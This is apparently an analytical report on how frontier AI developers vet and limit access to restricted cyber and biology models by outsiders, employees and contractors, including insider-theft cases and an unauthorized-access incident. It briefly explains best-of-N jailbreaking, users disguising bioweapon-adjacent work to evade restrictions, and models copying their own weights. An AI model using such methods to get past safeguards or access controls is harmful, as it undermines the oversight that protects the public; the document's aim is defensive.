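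In the current programme, individuals can get only Defense Access, and they go through the same identity check as the water utility's administrator. Anthropic advises applicants to send evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. For Red Team Access, Anthropic lets an organisation add only people on the team named in its application. If the organisation exceeds its seat limit, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit.

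In October Anthropic also listed reasons it might turn an organisation down, including work that is not mainly defensive and an identity it cannot confirm. It also considers whether a government could compel access or someone could divert the model's capabilities, and it is more cautious with firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. A security firm could be turned down on any of these grounds without having done anything wrong.

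Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic gives verified individuals its newest restricted model, Mythos 5.2. The practical difference is limited because the safeguards at the Defense tier still block most attack work. Both companies reserve most offensive help for vetted organisations.

### Biology: the institution has to vouch

At Anthropic, approval for cyber work does not cover biology, and the biology safeguards stay in place in all three cyber tiers. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says the safeguards on Mythos 5.1 are designed to support work in both fields, but biologists need a separate approval.

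OpenAI has published more about how it vets biologists, and it offers them no individual route. An earlier scheme, described in OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, admitted select institutions that already had service agreements. The terms in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* now cover organisations that want fewer restrictions on the company's mainline models. The person applying must show that they belong to the organisation and may act for it, and the research must fit the institution's mission. OpenAI also asks the organisation to confirm that it has:

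- channels for reporting misconduct, such as an anonymous hotline;
- basic controls on insiders, including periodic reviews of who has access, and background checks where appropriate;
- a named person who watches for insider threats and oversees use of the programme.

The customer must report suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours. It must also cover third-party claims that result from use in breach of the terms, unless it is a government body that the law forbids to agree to this. This liability gives the institution a financial reason to supervise its own scientists.

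For its specialised biology model, GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI looks for a clear public benefit, good governance and secure, limited access. The programme started with US companies in April and opened to eligible organisations worldwide in September, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). It again has two tiers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, Discovery covers everyday scientific work under stricter monitoring, and Research covers frontier work and includes the newest model. University labs in the United States can apply through their lead scientist, but approval for one lab does not extend to others.

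Relying on institutions makes more sense in biology than in cybersecurity. Much serious biological work needs a laboratory, and laboratories usually have safety staff, whereas many good bug hunters work alone from a laptop. However, an independent biologist with a sound project has nobody to vouch for them and so cannot get access.

### What does each check establish?

A genuine passport and a matching face are good evidence of an applicant's identity. Checking them deters some misuse, because people who have given their real names are easier to trace. But passing the check is poor evidence of what an applicant intends to do, since a criminal with no record or a foreign agent with a real passport can also pass.

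A registry entry or professional certificate is evidence of skill and a history in the field. This makes an honest purpose more likely, but an attacker needs the same skills. A signed promise to test only authorised systems is weaker evidence, because someone planning a crime would sign it too, but it gives the developer grounds to close the account later.

A hardware key shows that whoever is signing in has the key, which protects well against phishing and stolen passwords. But it does not stop a researcher from handing the key to a friend, and malware on a laptop that is already signed in may not need the key. OpenAI forbids sharing and resale but has to rely on monitoring to detect them.

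Monitoring is the only one of these checks that covers conduct. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI checks whether the model's behaviour matches what the user is authorised to do, and by default accepts programmatic requests only from approved networks, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. The network restriction would also make a stolen access key much less useful. But OpenAI can't monitor what it can't see, which is why it warned in April that it might limit permissive models for customers whose data it does not retain, or who use the models through other companies' platforms.

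Even good monitoring may not reveal a user's purpose. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports, citing the New York Times, that Anthropic cut off several users in 2026 whose work looked close to bioweapons research. They had evaded geographic restrictions and disguised their work. Anthropic still does not know whether they were trying to make a pathogen. It acted on the concealment, which seems reasonable because an honest scientist has much less reason to hide both location and purpose.

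### Who gets to defend themselves?

OpenAI presents identity checks as fairer than picking defenders by hand. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), published a week after Anthropic named its Project Glasswing partners, the company wrote that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It argued that risk depends on the user as well as the model, so developers should use clear, objective criteria, such as strong identity verification, and automate the process over time. Developers could then expand access as they gather evidence about users, without someone having to approve each one.

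The argument works fairly well for the first part of the application. Anyone can read the rules on age, paid plans and security keys, and a well-known researcher needs the same kind of key as a student. A published rule also lets far more people in than a private list of partners.

Checking documents works much less well for the remaining factors. No document can prove an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". A person or an automated system has to judge it, and will probably favour people who are already known. OpenAI listed the same factor in June, before it created Blue and Red. The company also decides which regions to serve, which individuals get Red as an exception and which Red customers get GPT-6 Cyber.

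Some of this discretion is defensible. Publishing the exact approval criteria would also help impostors, and deciding who can use a model rated Critical probably takes more thought than a checklist allows. But if verification fails and the account remains ineligible, OpenAI's support staff cannot override the result or explain the checks behind it. A refused researcher may not find out whether the problem was a blurred photograph, an unfamiliar nationality or a considered judgement about their work. OpenAI still decides centrally who gets to defend themselves, though partly through published rules.

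### An invented example: 10,000 applicants

Suppose 10,000 people apply to a trusted access programme and 10 of them are malicious. The check catches 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly refuses 5% of the honest ones. These numbers are invented, and neither company gives the real ones in its programme rules.

The check refuses nine of the ten malicious applicants, but also 5% of the 9,990 honest ones, or about 500 people. More than 98% of refusals are therefore mistakes (499.5 ÷ 508.5), even though the check is quite accurate, because so few applicants are malicious. If it wrongly refused only 1% of honest applicants, about 92% of refusals would still be mistakes.

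A refusal is thus very weak evidence against the person refused, and there is a strong case for allowing appeals. If everyone refused got a second review that was just as accurate and made its errors independently of the first, it would admit about 475 of the 500 honest applicants, leaving 25 wrongly refused. It would also admit, on average, 0.9 of the nine malicious ones, nearly doubling the number who get through. Whether appeals are worth that risk depends on what an approved account can do. They probably are for Daybreak Blue, which adds little offensive help, but with GPT-6 Cyber, one extra attacker could do more harm than delaying several hundred researchers would.

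Simply letting people reapply is a worse remedy. Anthropic allows a new application after seven days. If a malicious applicant had an independent 10% chance of getting in on each attempt, seven attempts would give about a 52% chance. Real attempts are not independent, because a bad forgery tends to fail for the same reason each time, but an honest person with an unusual document will keep failing too. A useful appeal needs new evidence or a reviewer who looks at something different.

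The check will stop careless malicious applicants first, so one who gets through is more likely to have a convincing employer and a clean identity. The developer then has to find that one account among about 9,500. If its monitoring wrongly flagged just 1% of honest accounts, it would produce about 95 false alarms and at most one real one. Closing every flagged account automatically would shut out honest users, as the entry check does, but in the middle of their work. Anthropic's default rule that people review automated flags is therefore justified, provided the reviewers have enough time and information to tell a penetration test from a real attack.

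## How do developers vet and limit their own employees?

Anthropic employees review flagged accounts, and employees can usually do more damage than the customers they watch. Developers vet employees to decide whom to trust, and limit what they can do to reduce the damage a trusted person could cause. Vetting includes background checks before hiring, disclosure of outside jobs and investments that could conflict with the work, and repeat checks later, because people acquire debts, grudges and side businesses. Under a need-to-know rule, employees get only the files and systems their work requires. The riskiest actions, such as copying model weights, need a second person's approval. Developers also log what employees open and run, and remove their access when they leave.

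A company needs both vetting and access limits. Background checks at hiring miss anyone whose loyalties change after joining. Access limits do little to restrain the few engineers who maintain the systems that enforce those limits, so the company has to rely mostly on vetting for them.

### What do the companies say they do?

OpenAI described some of its limits on employee access in *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI*, a 2024 post. Access to the storage that holds model weights requires approval from more than one person and expires after a set time unless renewed. Without expiry, old permissions tend to pile up as people change teams.

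In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI used a practice called "information tenting", under which only people admitted to a project could discuss it in shared offices. The company also kept some of its technology on offline computers, required fingerprint scans to enter some areas, and blocked unapproved outgoing internet connections.

Anthropic published a list of protections in May 2025, when it first applied the third level of its safety standard (ASL-3) to a model. Anthropic counted more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access to weights and a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Weights are very large files, so the limit gives security staff time to notice a theft. But days earlier, Anthropic had narrowed the standard to exclude theft by "sophisticated insiders", meaning employees who have, or can request, lasting access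 to systems that process the weights and are therefore best placed to steal them.

The companies also train staff to recognise spies. The Wall Street Journal, in an article carried by Mint, describes an OpenAI training scenario in which a friendly parent at a playground keeps asking an employee about work and turns out to be a spy. OpenAI tells employees not to wear its logo outside the office and to wipe whiteboards in case someone has recruited the cleaners. Anthropic and Google have given similar warnings. OpenAI has also reportedly hired from the CIA (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*).

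The OpenAI and Anthropic documents mostly concern limits on employees. They state that access to weights requires two approvals, but not how many people have that access, what would disqualify a candidate, or how often the company repeats background checks. OpenAI itself asks biology labs about their insider controls before giving them access to its models. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a published list of disqualifying facts would show a foreign intelligence service what to hide, but the number of people with access to the weights would be much less useful to a spy.

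### How much could an ordinary OpenAI employee see?

A November 2026 Reuters report on OpenAI's internal security, carried by NDTV, relied on five people familiar with the company's practices. They said that OpenAI stored most of its code in one large repository, so anyone with access could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The company had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack. Three of the people said that staff often modified internal tools, such as the sandboxes for stress-testing new models, and that these changes were not always checked for security problems.

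Staff had raised such concerns with executives and the board since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. Some came to believe that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository holds only part of its code and does not include the model weights. It said it now reviews its internal tools regularly. One of the five people agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work. Reuters also reported that in August an executive reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to improve its security infrastructure.

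These accounts are compatible, because the sources described years of practice and OpenAI mostly described its current rules. In July, three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, and from there reached internal systems, including the shared repository. Need-to-know rules would have helped even though every employee involved was honest, because an intruder who takes over an account can see whatever its owner can see.

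The repository's size used to give some protection, since an intruder could spend weeks trying to find what they wanted. AI agents can now search that much code quickly, so wide access is more dangerous than it was when OpenAI first allowed it.

### The recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026 OpenAI's security staff found a thumb-sized audio recorder, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port, behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. On 9 October federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi citizen who had been an engineer at the company since July 2025. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), he was not authorized to enter the room, but security cameras had recorded him near it on several dates.

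The L.A. Times' *Here's what we know about the man* (2026) gives more details from the criminal complaint. Prosecutors say that Alfozan asked an internal tool where the company's leaders met, and that someone using a chatbot account associated with his wife asked how to capture audio and encrypt a memory card. The room had no camera, so OpenAI installed one, which allegedly filmed him checking behind the television. OpenAI fired him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

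Officials spoke of foreign threats and national security when they announced Alfozan's arrest, but prosecutors charged him only with intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. His lawyer, William Pernik, called the allegations "wholly out of character", said Alfozan had booked his flight to Saudi Arabia before the arrest, and urged people not to make assumptions because of his nationality.

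In October prosecutors pointed to the Saudi engineer's frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who had tried to recruit him for an AI venture. They argued he might have wanted to help his business prospects, a foreign government, or both, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. By mid-November they had told the court they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent.

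On 24 November Judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond. Tse found that the recording charge did not justify holding him and that there was "no spy story" at that point, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. At the same hearing, a prosecutor said investigators had found 540 recordings on one of Alfozan's devices, dozens of them of OpenAI meetings, and trade-secret material on his computer. An engineer may have such material for work, so possessing it does not prove theft. Another of his lawyers, David Rizk, predicted that most or all of the government's concerns would prove illusory. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to seek a delay.

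If the allegations are true, two limits failed. Only executives and their assistants could book the room, but that rule did not keep an engineer out. The internal tool also let him ask questions he had no obvious need to ask, including, Reuters reports, which OpenAI officials were likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers. The record of those questions later became evidence, which is one purpose of logging.

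It is harder to say whether vetting failed. Alfozan had degrees from MIT and Berkeley and had worked at Meta for five years. He was publicly listed as a venture partner at an investment firm in Riyadh, and had talked on a podcast about eventually returning to Saudi Arabia. A conflict-of-interest check should have found the investment role. But many honest engineers invest in their home countries or plan to return, so finding it would have justified at most a conversation and perhaps some limits on his work. It is not public whether OpenAI knew about the role or had approved it.

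### Linwei Ding at Google

The case of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, has gone much further through the courts. Google hired him in 2019 to work on software for the data centres that train AI models. From May 2022 to May 2023 he uploaded confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account, more than 1,000 of them according to the later of two indictments. The files covered the design of Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer.

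Prosecutors alleged that he copied the material into Apple's Notes application and converted it to PDFs to avoid detection, according to ABC News' 2024 report *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*. Google's investigators did not confront him until December 2023, about a year and a half after the first upload. He told them he did not intend to leave, but within weeks he had downloaded the files to his own computer and resigned.

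Hiring checks in 2019 could not have found this Google employee's conflict of interest, because it did not exist yet. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that a Chinese start-up offered him the post of chief technology officer several months after the copying began, and that he founded his own company in China in 2023. Prosecutors said he did not tell Google about his connection to either company. While he was in China promoting his company, an intern allegedly used his badge several times to make it look as though he was in the office. Repeating the checks, or comparing his badge records with his travel, might have exposed him earlier.

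The former Google engineer's lawyers argued that much of the material was available to a wide range of Google employees and contractors, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). The jury rejected the argument, but it gives developers a legal reason to limit access more tightly. US law protects a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and wide internal access makes that harder to show.

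In January 2026 the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government when he took the files. The trade-secret convictions stood. Many later articles still describe him as having stolen for China. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to 12 months less a day in prison and two years of supervised release, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The judge considered the standard range of zero to six months too low.

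Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him, Hess (2026) reported in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

An employee's last weeks are an obvious time to monitor them, because removing access on the final day is too late if they have already copied the files. Honest departures raise similar worries, since AI staff often move between rivals. Apple and OpenAI have been in litigation over claims that poached employees took confidential files, and xAI has sued an engineer who left for OpenAI.

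### How secure are the weights against insiders?

In its 2024 report on securing model weights, RAND identified 38 distinct ways to steal them and defined five security levels based on which attackers a developer could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers the developer could probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
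| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-level hackers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

SL3 is the lowest security level that covers insider threats. Anthropic's 2025 standard did not cover the company's most privileged insiders, so on that point it required less than SL3. An employee recruited by a state is harder to stop than one acting alone, because the state can supply money, tools and training.

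Google DeepMind adopted RAND's scale in its Frontier Safety Framework. In the 2025 versions, it recommended SL2 for most dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks, and SL3 or SL4 for models that could greatly speed up or automate AI research. Outsiders can't tell from these recommendations which level Google has reached.

The break-ins of 2026 are better, though partial, evidence of how secure developers are. Hacktron had three researchers and a commercially available type of tool, far less than a state could use. In October a start-up called Cathedral Systems said it had hacked Anthropic and read Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive model details. Anthropic said the data included business contacts and basic account records. RAND's levels measure how well model weights are protected, and neither incident is known to have exposed weights. But if small teams can get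 into internal systems, it would be surprising if either company could reliably keep out a major intelligence service.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, makes some of these controls a formal commitment. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have. The measures in its safety and security chapter include background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to unreleased weights or to the systems that manage that access, training in recognising and reporting insider threats, and an audit at least every six months of who is authorised to access the weights. A signatory may use different measures if they achieve the same objective.

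The code treats the model itself as a possible insider. It calls for developers to run models in sandboxes so that the models cannot copy their own weights out, and to check training data for tampering. It does not specify what a background check should cover or what result should disqualify someone.

### Should foreign employees have less access?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all employ large numbers of foreign nationals. Several Trump administration officials see employing Chinese nationals at such companies as a national-security weakness, and allege that some of these employees share secrets with Beijing. According to Mint's *AI national security threat*, Amy Kremer, who chairs the advocacy group Humans First, argues that a spy need not steal a whole model, because it is enough to learn what a company is working on and who its partners are. The argument has some force, since a recording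 of a strategy meeting could be valuable to a rival government and controls on model weights would not stop someone from making one. Foreign governments can also put pressure on employees' relatives who still live in their countries, which makes some employees vulnerable through no fault of their own.

AI companies depend heavily on foreign researchers. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, by Khawam and Schnabel, cites an estimate that roughly 70% of leading US-based AI researchers in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. It also cites a count in which 38% of authors at leading AI conferences had taken their first degree in China. Excluding foreign researchers would send many of them to competitors, including Chinese ones. In a Quincy Institute brief on students and research more generally, Simon (2026) calls excluding people by nationality strategic self-harm and prefers openness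 by default, with targeted safeguards in sensitive fields.

According to The Information, as cited by Khawam and Schnabel, officials considered barring foreign employees from frontier models, but industry objections kept the idea out of the June executive order. An export directive later that month briefly had much the same effect at Anthropic as a ban would have.

Nationality rules based on US export law's definition of a foreign person would also have missed the two best-known suspects. Alfozan became a permanent resident in 2020 and Ding in 2021, so neither met that definition at the time of the alleged or proven conduct. To cover them, a developer would have to restrict permanent residents too, which discrimination law limits. Even that would not have covered Saudi Arabia's best-known recruit in Silicon Valley, the former Twitter employee Ahmad Abouammo, who was a US citizen.

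Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by national origin. Immigration law separately forbids most employers to reject citizens, refugees and many permanent residents because of their citizenship status. Both laws make exceptions for certain requirements that the government imposes, but an employer that goes beyond those requirements takes a legal risk. In 2023 General Motors paid $365,000 to settle Justice Department claims that it had demanded unnecessary documents from permanent residents as part of its export compliance process. A lab that excludes people on its own initiative is therefore in a weaker legal position than one following a federal rule, which gives labs a reason to want the government involved.

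### Help from the government, and vetting by risk

The government has offered to help companies vet their employees. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) required the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with "willing" companies within 120 days, by early October. The help may include "assisting with personnel vetting", sharing threat intelligence and holding joint security exercises. Agencies hold intelligence about foreign recruiters that no company could collect, so their help could substantially improve vetting. However, the memorandum sets no vetting standard and does not make clear whether the agency or the employer would make the final decision. It also creates no enforceable rights, so a rejected employee could not use it to challenge the decision.

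*Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that the U.S. government must treat lab security as a national-security responsibility instead of a private business decision.

Khawam and Schnabel propose something more limited. Defence contractors, chipmakers and universities have long used technology control plans, written procedures for who may reach controlled technology and on what conditions. AI developers could adapt these plans and match the depth of vetting to the harm that each person's access could cause:

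- Most employees would need only a check of their legal status and of government restriction lists.
- People who query unreleased models, or test them for dangerous biological or cyber skills, would face a review of their "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel, business ties and continuing relationships.
- The few who could move raw weights or disable safeguards would fill in a detailed questionnaire and undergo continuous vetting, based on the guidelines that the government uses for security clearances.

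Developers should log employees' prompts to internal AI models and the models' outputs. In other industries, a log of who opened which file is usually enough, but an internal model can generate controlled information that was never in any file.

This is better than a nationality ban because it focuses on the people who could do the most harm. But its middle tier still depends on nationality more than it seems to. An engineer from Shanghai who visits home every year and calls her parents every week has regular travel and continuing contacts, while a colleague from Ohio with large gambling debts has neither. Reviewers would need to treat contacts as a reason to ask questions, because treating them as grounds for refusal would bring back much of the ban.

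Model access is also only one measure of risk. The prosecutors say Alfozan's conduct involved a meeting room and a $24 device, so a scheme that ranks jobs by model access could have put him in a low tier.

Export rules let companies share certain controlled technology with nationals of partner countries without a licence, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. A company has to apply for a separate licence for each person, who must stay away from the controlled work while the application is pending. For weapons-related technical data, US policy is to deny licences for Chinese nationals. Khawam and Schnabel would bar those employees from work designed to draw weapons information from a model, such as some biological tests, but not from frontier models in general.

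### Who audits an employer's vetting?

The usual check inside a technology control plan is "self-evaluation", so the company that vets its employees also evaluates its own work. Boards can oversee management, but the Reuters account suggests that after years of complaints to OpenAI's leaders and directors, some staff still doubted that anything would change.

Some outsiders look at parts of the process. Anthropic and OpenAI have both obtained certification under ISO 27001, an international standard for information security that includes background checks proportionate to the sensitivity of the information. An auditor can sample personnel records to see whether the company carried out its checks. But a company chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers, and a completed check doesn't show that the company judged the person well. The EU's code provides for outside security reviews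 where necessary and requires signatories to describe their security measures to the European AI Office. California's frontier AI law of 2025 requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from both internal and external parties. Neither the code nor the law assigns an outside body to decide routinely whether a particular employee should have had access.

Government help would not fill this gap, because an agency that recommends whom to trust is taking part in the decision. Its involvement could even make the decision harder to contest. California law gives job candidates the right to request a copy of certain background reports that employers buy from outside investigators. In Senate testimony, Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, said this right can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because they should not share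 a counterintelligence assessment with the candidate. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government could keep the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation, or that Congress could override the state rules for a narrow set of jobs.

The secrecy may sometimes be necessary, but an employee who loses a job over a secret recommendation has little information with which to contest it. In the clearance system that Khawam and Schnabel borrow from, a defence contractor's employee who is refused a clearance can usually ask for a hearing before an administrative judge, which is a partial remedy. An AI developer could adopt that system's questionnaire without offering employees a hearing.

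Someone wrongly refused has a reason to complain, and courts can correct some unfair refusals through discrimination suits, one employee at a time and often years later. Courts are much less useful when a company trusts the wrong person, because outsiders may learn of the mistake only if that person is caught.

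## What happens to control once a partner or contractor has access?

A developer chooses the engineers it hires, but when it approves an organisation, it mostly lets an administrator there choose who gets access. Anthropic lets the administrator add more people later without a new application.

A bank approved to attack its own payment software might hire a testing firm, which might hire freelancers, and the developer would know none of them. Anthropic tries to keep this chain short by telling organisations that rely on outside testers to have the testing firm apply for access directly. Google's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum* requires resellers of its advanced models to bind their own customers to equivalent duties and let Google enforce those duties directly. Anthropic's *Claude Partner Network Agreement*, which is not specific to restricted models, makes partners as responsible for their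 representatives' conduct as for their own. This gives partners a reason to choose people carefully, but it mostly determines who is responsible after something goes wrong.

### Which conditions can a developer attach?

A developer can enforce some conditions in software, so a customer cannot get around them by signing a false statement. In its two higher tiers, Anthropic counts the seats in use, including one for every administrator. It also makes customers in those tiers turn off API keys (long passwords that let a program use the model) and keeps a workspace inactive until its settings comply, according to its *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console*.

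Anthropic relies on the customer's word for other conditions, including background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic. It also relies largely on the customer's word for who uses the model. In the higher tiers, an administrator may add only people on the team named in the application. But for an in-house team, Anthropic's published instructions say to give the team's name, lead and "approximate headcount", not a list of members. Anthropic therefore could not necessarily tell from the application if an administrator added someone from outside the team, such as a friend in marketing.

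Limits on what customers may use their access for are also hard to enforce. By default, Anthropic approves customers only for work on their own systems, and it can remove a customer that serves clients without permission. But a request to attack a payment program looks much the same whether the tester's employer or a client wrote the program.

Data retention lets the developer check how its models are used. By default, Anthropic keeps data for 30 days for Covered Models, its term for models with elevated risk, which is unrelated to the executive order's "covered frontier model". Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests. In "best-of-N jailbreaking", for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets past the safeguards. Only a small set of approved reviewers can read retained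 conversations, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do.

That log is a check on Anthropic's reviewers. Anthropic's published list of security controls for customers does not include logging what the customers' own users do, though many companies would log this anyway.

Anthropic is also introducing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which let customers keep the retained data in cloud storage they control. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that this can match the protection of zero data retention while still letting the company police malicious use. Automated monitoring continues, but a customer under suspicion would hold the evidence, so a later investigation might depend on its cooperation.

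Audit rights are the least documented condition. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* let Anthropic retain and review data from Covered Models but give it no right to inspect a customer's devices, personnel files or user lists. Anthropic shows any additional programme terms only to applicants, so those terms could include an audit right. The nearest public equivalent is much weaker than a right to inspect. A 2025 version of Anthropic's terms from the reseller Carahsoft requires customers to answer reasonable requests to verify their identity and use.

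By contrast, the programme's terms give Anthropic broad power to suspend or end a customer's access "with notice, if any". This is probably the strongest condition a developer has, but the developer has to know that something is wrong before using it.

### The April 2026 breach

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (21 April 2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it, and had used it regularly since.

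Bloomberg relied on documents and one person, who asked not to be named for fear of reprisal. The group that gained access to Mythos also provided screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. An extract in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* indicates that the source worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group used that person's access. The source therefore had first-hand knowledge, but also a motive to make the episode sound harmless.

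The group combined the contractor's existing access with a guess about where the model was online. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that, to make this guess, the group drew on information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training start-up. None of these accounts suggests that the group obtained the model weights.

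Anthropic confirmed much less than the headlines suggested. It said it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview" through a vendor's environment, and that it had no evidence the activity had affected its core systems or spread beyond that environment. *Anthropic Probes Unauthorized Access to Mythos During Restricted Trial*, a Particle.news summary of an AFP report, adds that vendors used the environment for development and that it was separate from the systems for paying customers.

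The accounts of the group's launch-day access, regular use and motives all depend on Bloomberg's reporting. SiliconANGLE (2026) notes that the source said the group had not used the model for cybersecurity. A live demonstration is good evidence that the group had access, but not of what it had done in the previous two weeks. SC Media's *Anthropic probes alleged third-party breach of Claude Mythos* adds that the group tried other unreleased Anthropic models. That account is third-hand, and Anthropic has not confirmed it.

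Secondary accounts give different dates. Jungco (2026), in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*, first puts the access "just days after" the release and then reports that it began the same day, which Bloomberg's account supports. OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) is dated 20 April, a day before Bloomberg published. The entry also covers government use of Mythos, so its date may come from an earlier article on that subject. Bloomberg published at 21:41 UTC on Tuesday 21 April, when it was already Wednesday in Asia, and some accounts give the day as Wednesday.

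The group reportedly got in through one of Anthropic's own contractors, so the same thing could have happened if Anthropic had admitted no partners. David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, told Fortune that a leak was "bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. This is reasonable as a general argument, but it does not match the reported route in this case. Lindner also said that China must already have breached the model. A state could have tried the same route, but he offered no evidence that one had.

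The case also shows a weakness in monitoring what people type. Anthropic's automated systems look for harmful content, so they would have had little to flag if the group did only harmless things, as The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* also reports. To catch the group, someone would have had to compare the people using the environment with the people allowed to use it. As far as is publicly known, the access came to light because a participant talked to a reporter, which a group that wanted to attack hospitals would not have done.

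Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome of its investigation, named the contractor or said when it cut off the group. It tightened its rules for customers in the following months, adding security requirements and data retention in June and publishing a list of required controls in October. Anthropic did not present any of these changes as a response to the breach. They apply to customers, so they do not show whether Anthropic has changed how its own contractors get access to unreleased models.

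### How much do extra accounts add to the risk?

Suppose a developer approves 200 organisations and each gives 50 people access, for a total of 10,000 accounts. Suppose each account independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being compromised in a year. These numbers are invented.

The chance that one account stays safe is 0.9999. The chance that all 10,000 do is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%, which leaves about a 63% chance of at least one compromise. The table gives the results for other cases.

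| Accounts | Yearly chance for each account | Chance of at least one compromise |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 39% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10% |
| 50 | 1 in 100 | 39% |

Anthropic caps Specialized Access at 25 users per organisation. The same limit here would halve the number of accounts to 5,000, but the chance of at least one compromise would still be 39%. Cutting each account's chance of compromise to a tenth would help much more. A single careless contractor with 50 accounts, each with a 1 in 100 chance of compromise, adds as much risk as 5,000 well-protected accounts. A developer with limited time should therefore look for its weakest partners and suppliers before it trims the user lists of its strongest.

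The assumption of independence is wrong for several reasons. Colleagues share an administrator, a sign-in system and often the same laptops, so an intruder who takes over the administrator's account may get all 50 accounts at once. If an organisation's accounts were always compromised together, there would be only 200 independent targets, and the chance of at least one compromise would drop to about 2% a year. But each compromise would expose 50 accounts, so the expected number of compromised accounts would still be one a year. A flaw in a sign-in service that many of the organisations use could expose thousands of accounts. Attackers also choose their targets, and one who learns from a leak at one company, as the April group reportedly did, has a better chance of getting into the next.

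### Wide defence or tight containment?

Giving more users access has benefits. By early June, Glasswing's first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic. Mozilla alone used the model to find and patch 271 flaws in its Firefox browser, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. A rule that kept the chance of any leak close to zero would have prevented most of this work.

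The harm from a leaked account depends on what it lets the user do. Anthropic's safeguards still block most attack work in Defense Access, so a thief would gain fairly little from one of these accounts. Anthropic can therefore reasonably grant many of them. A stolen Red Team account would be far more useful to a criminal, which justifies the cap of 75 users.

Containment also loses value over time. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Keeping Mythos away from attackers therefore gives defenders time to patch, and that time is most valuable in the first weeks, when the April group already had access.

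A developer can also extend a model's benefits to more organizations without giving each one accounts. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes building Mythos into security tools that defenders already use. A water utility with six security staff might be better off with such a tool than with six accounts. However, the toolmaker becomes a much more attractive target, so the developer has to check it more thoroughly than an ordinary customer.

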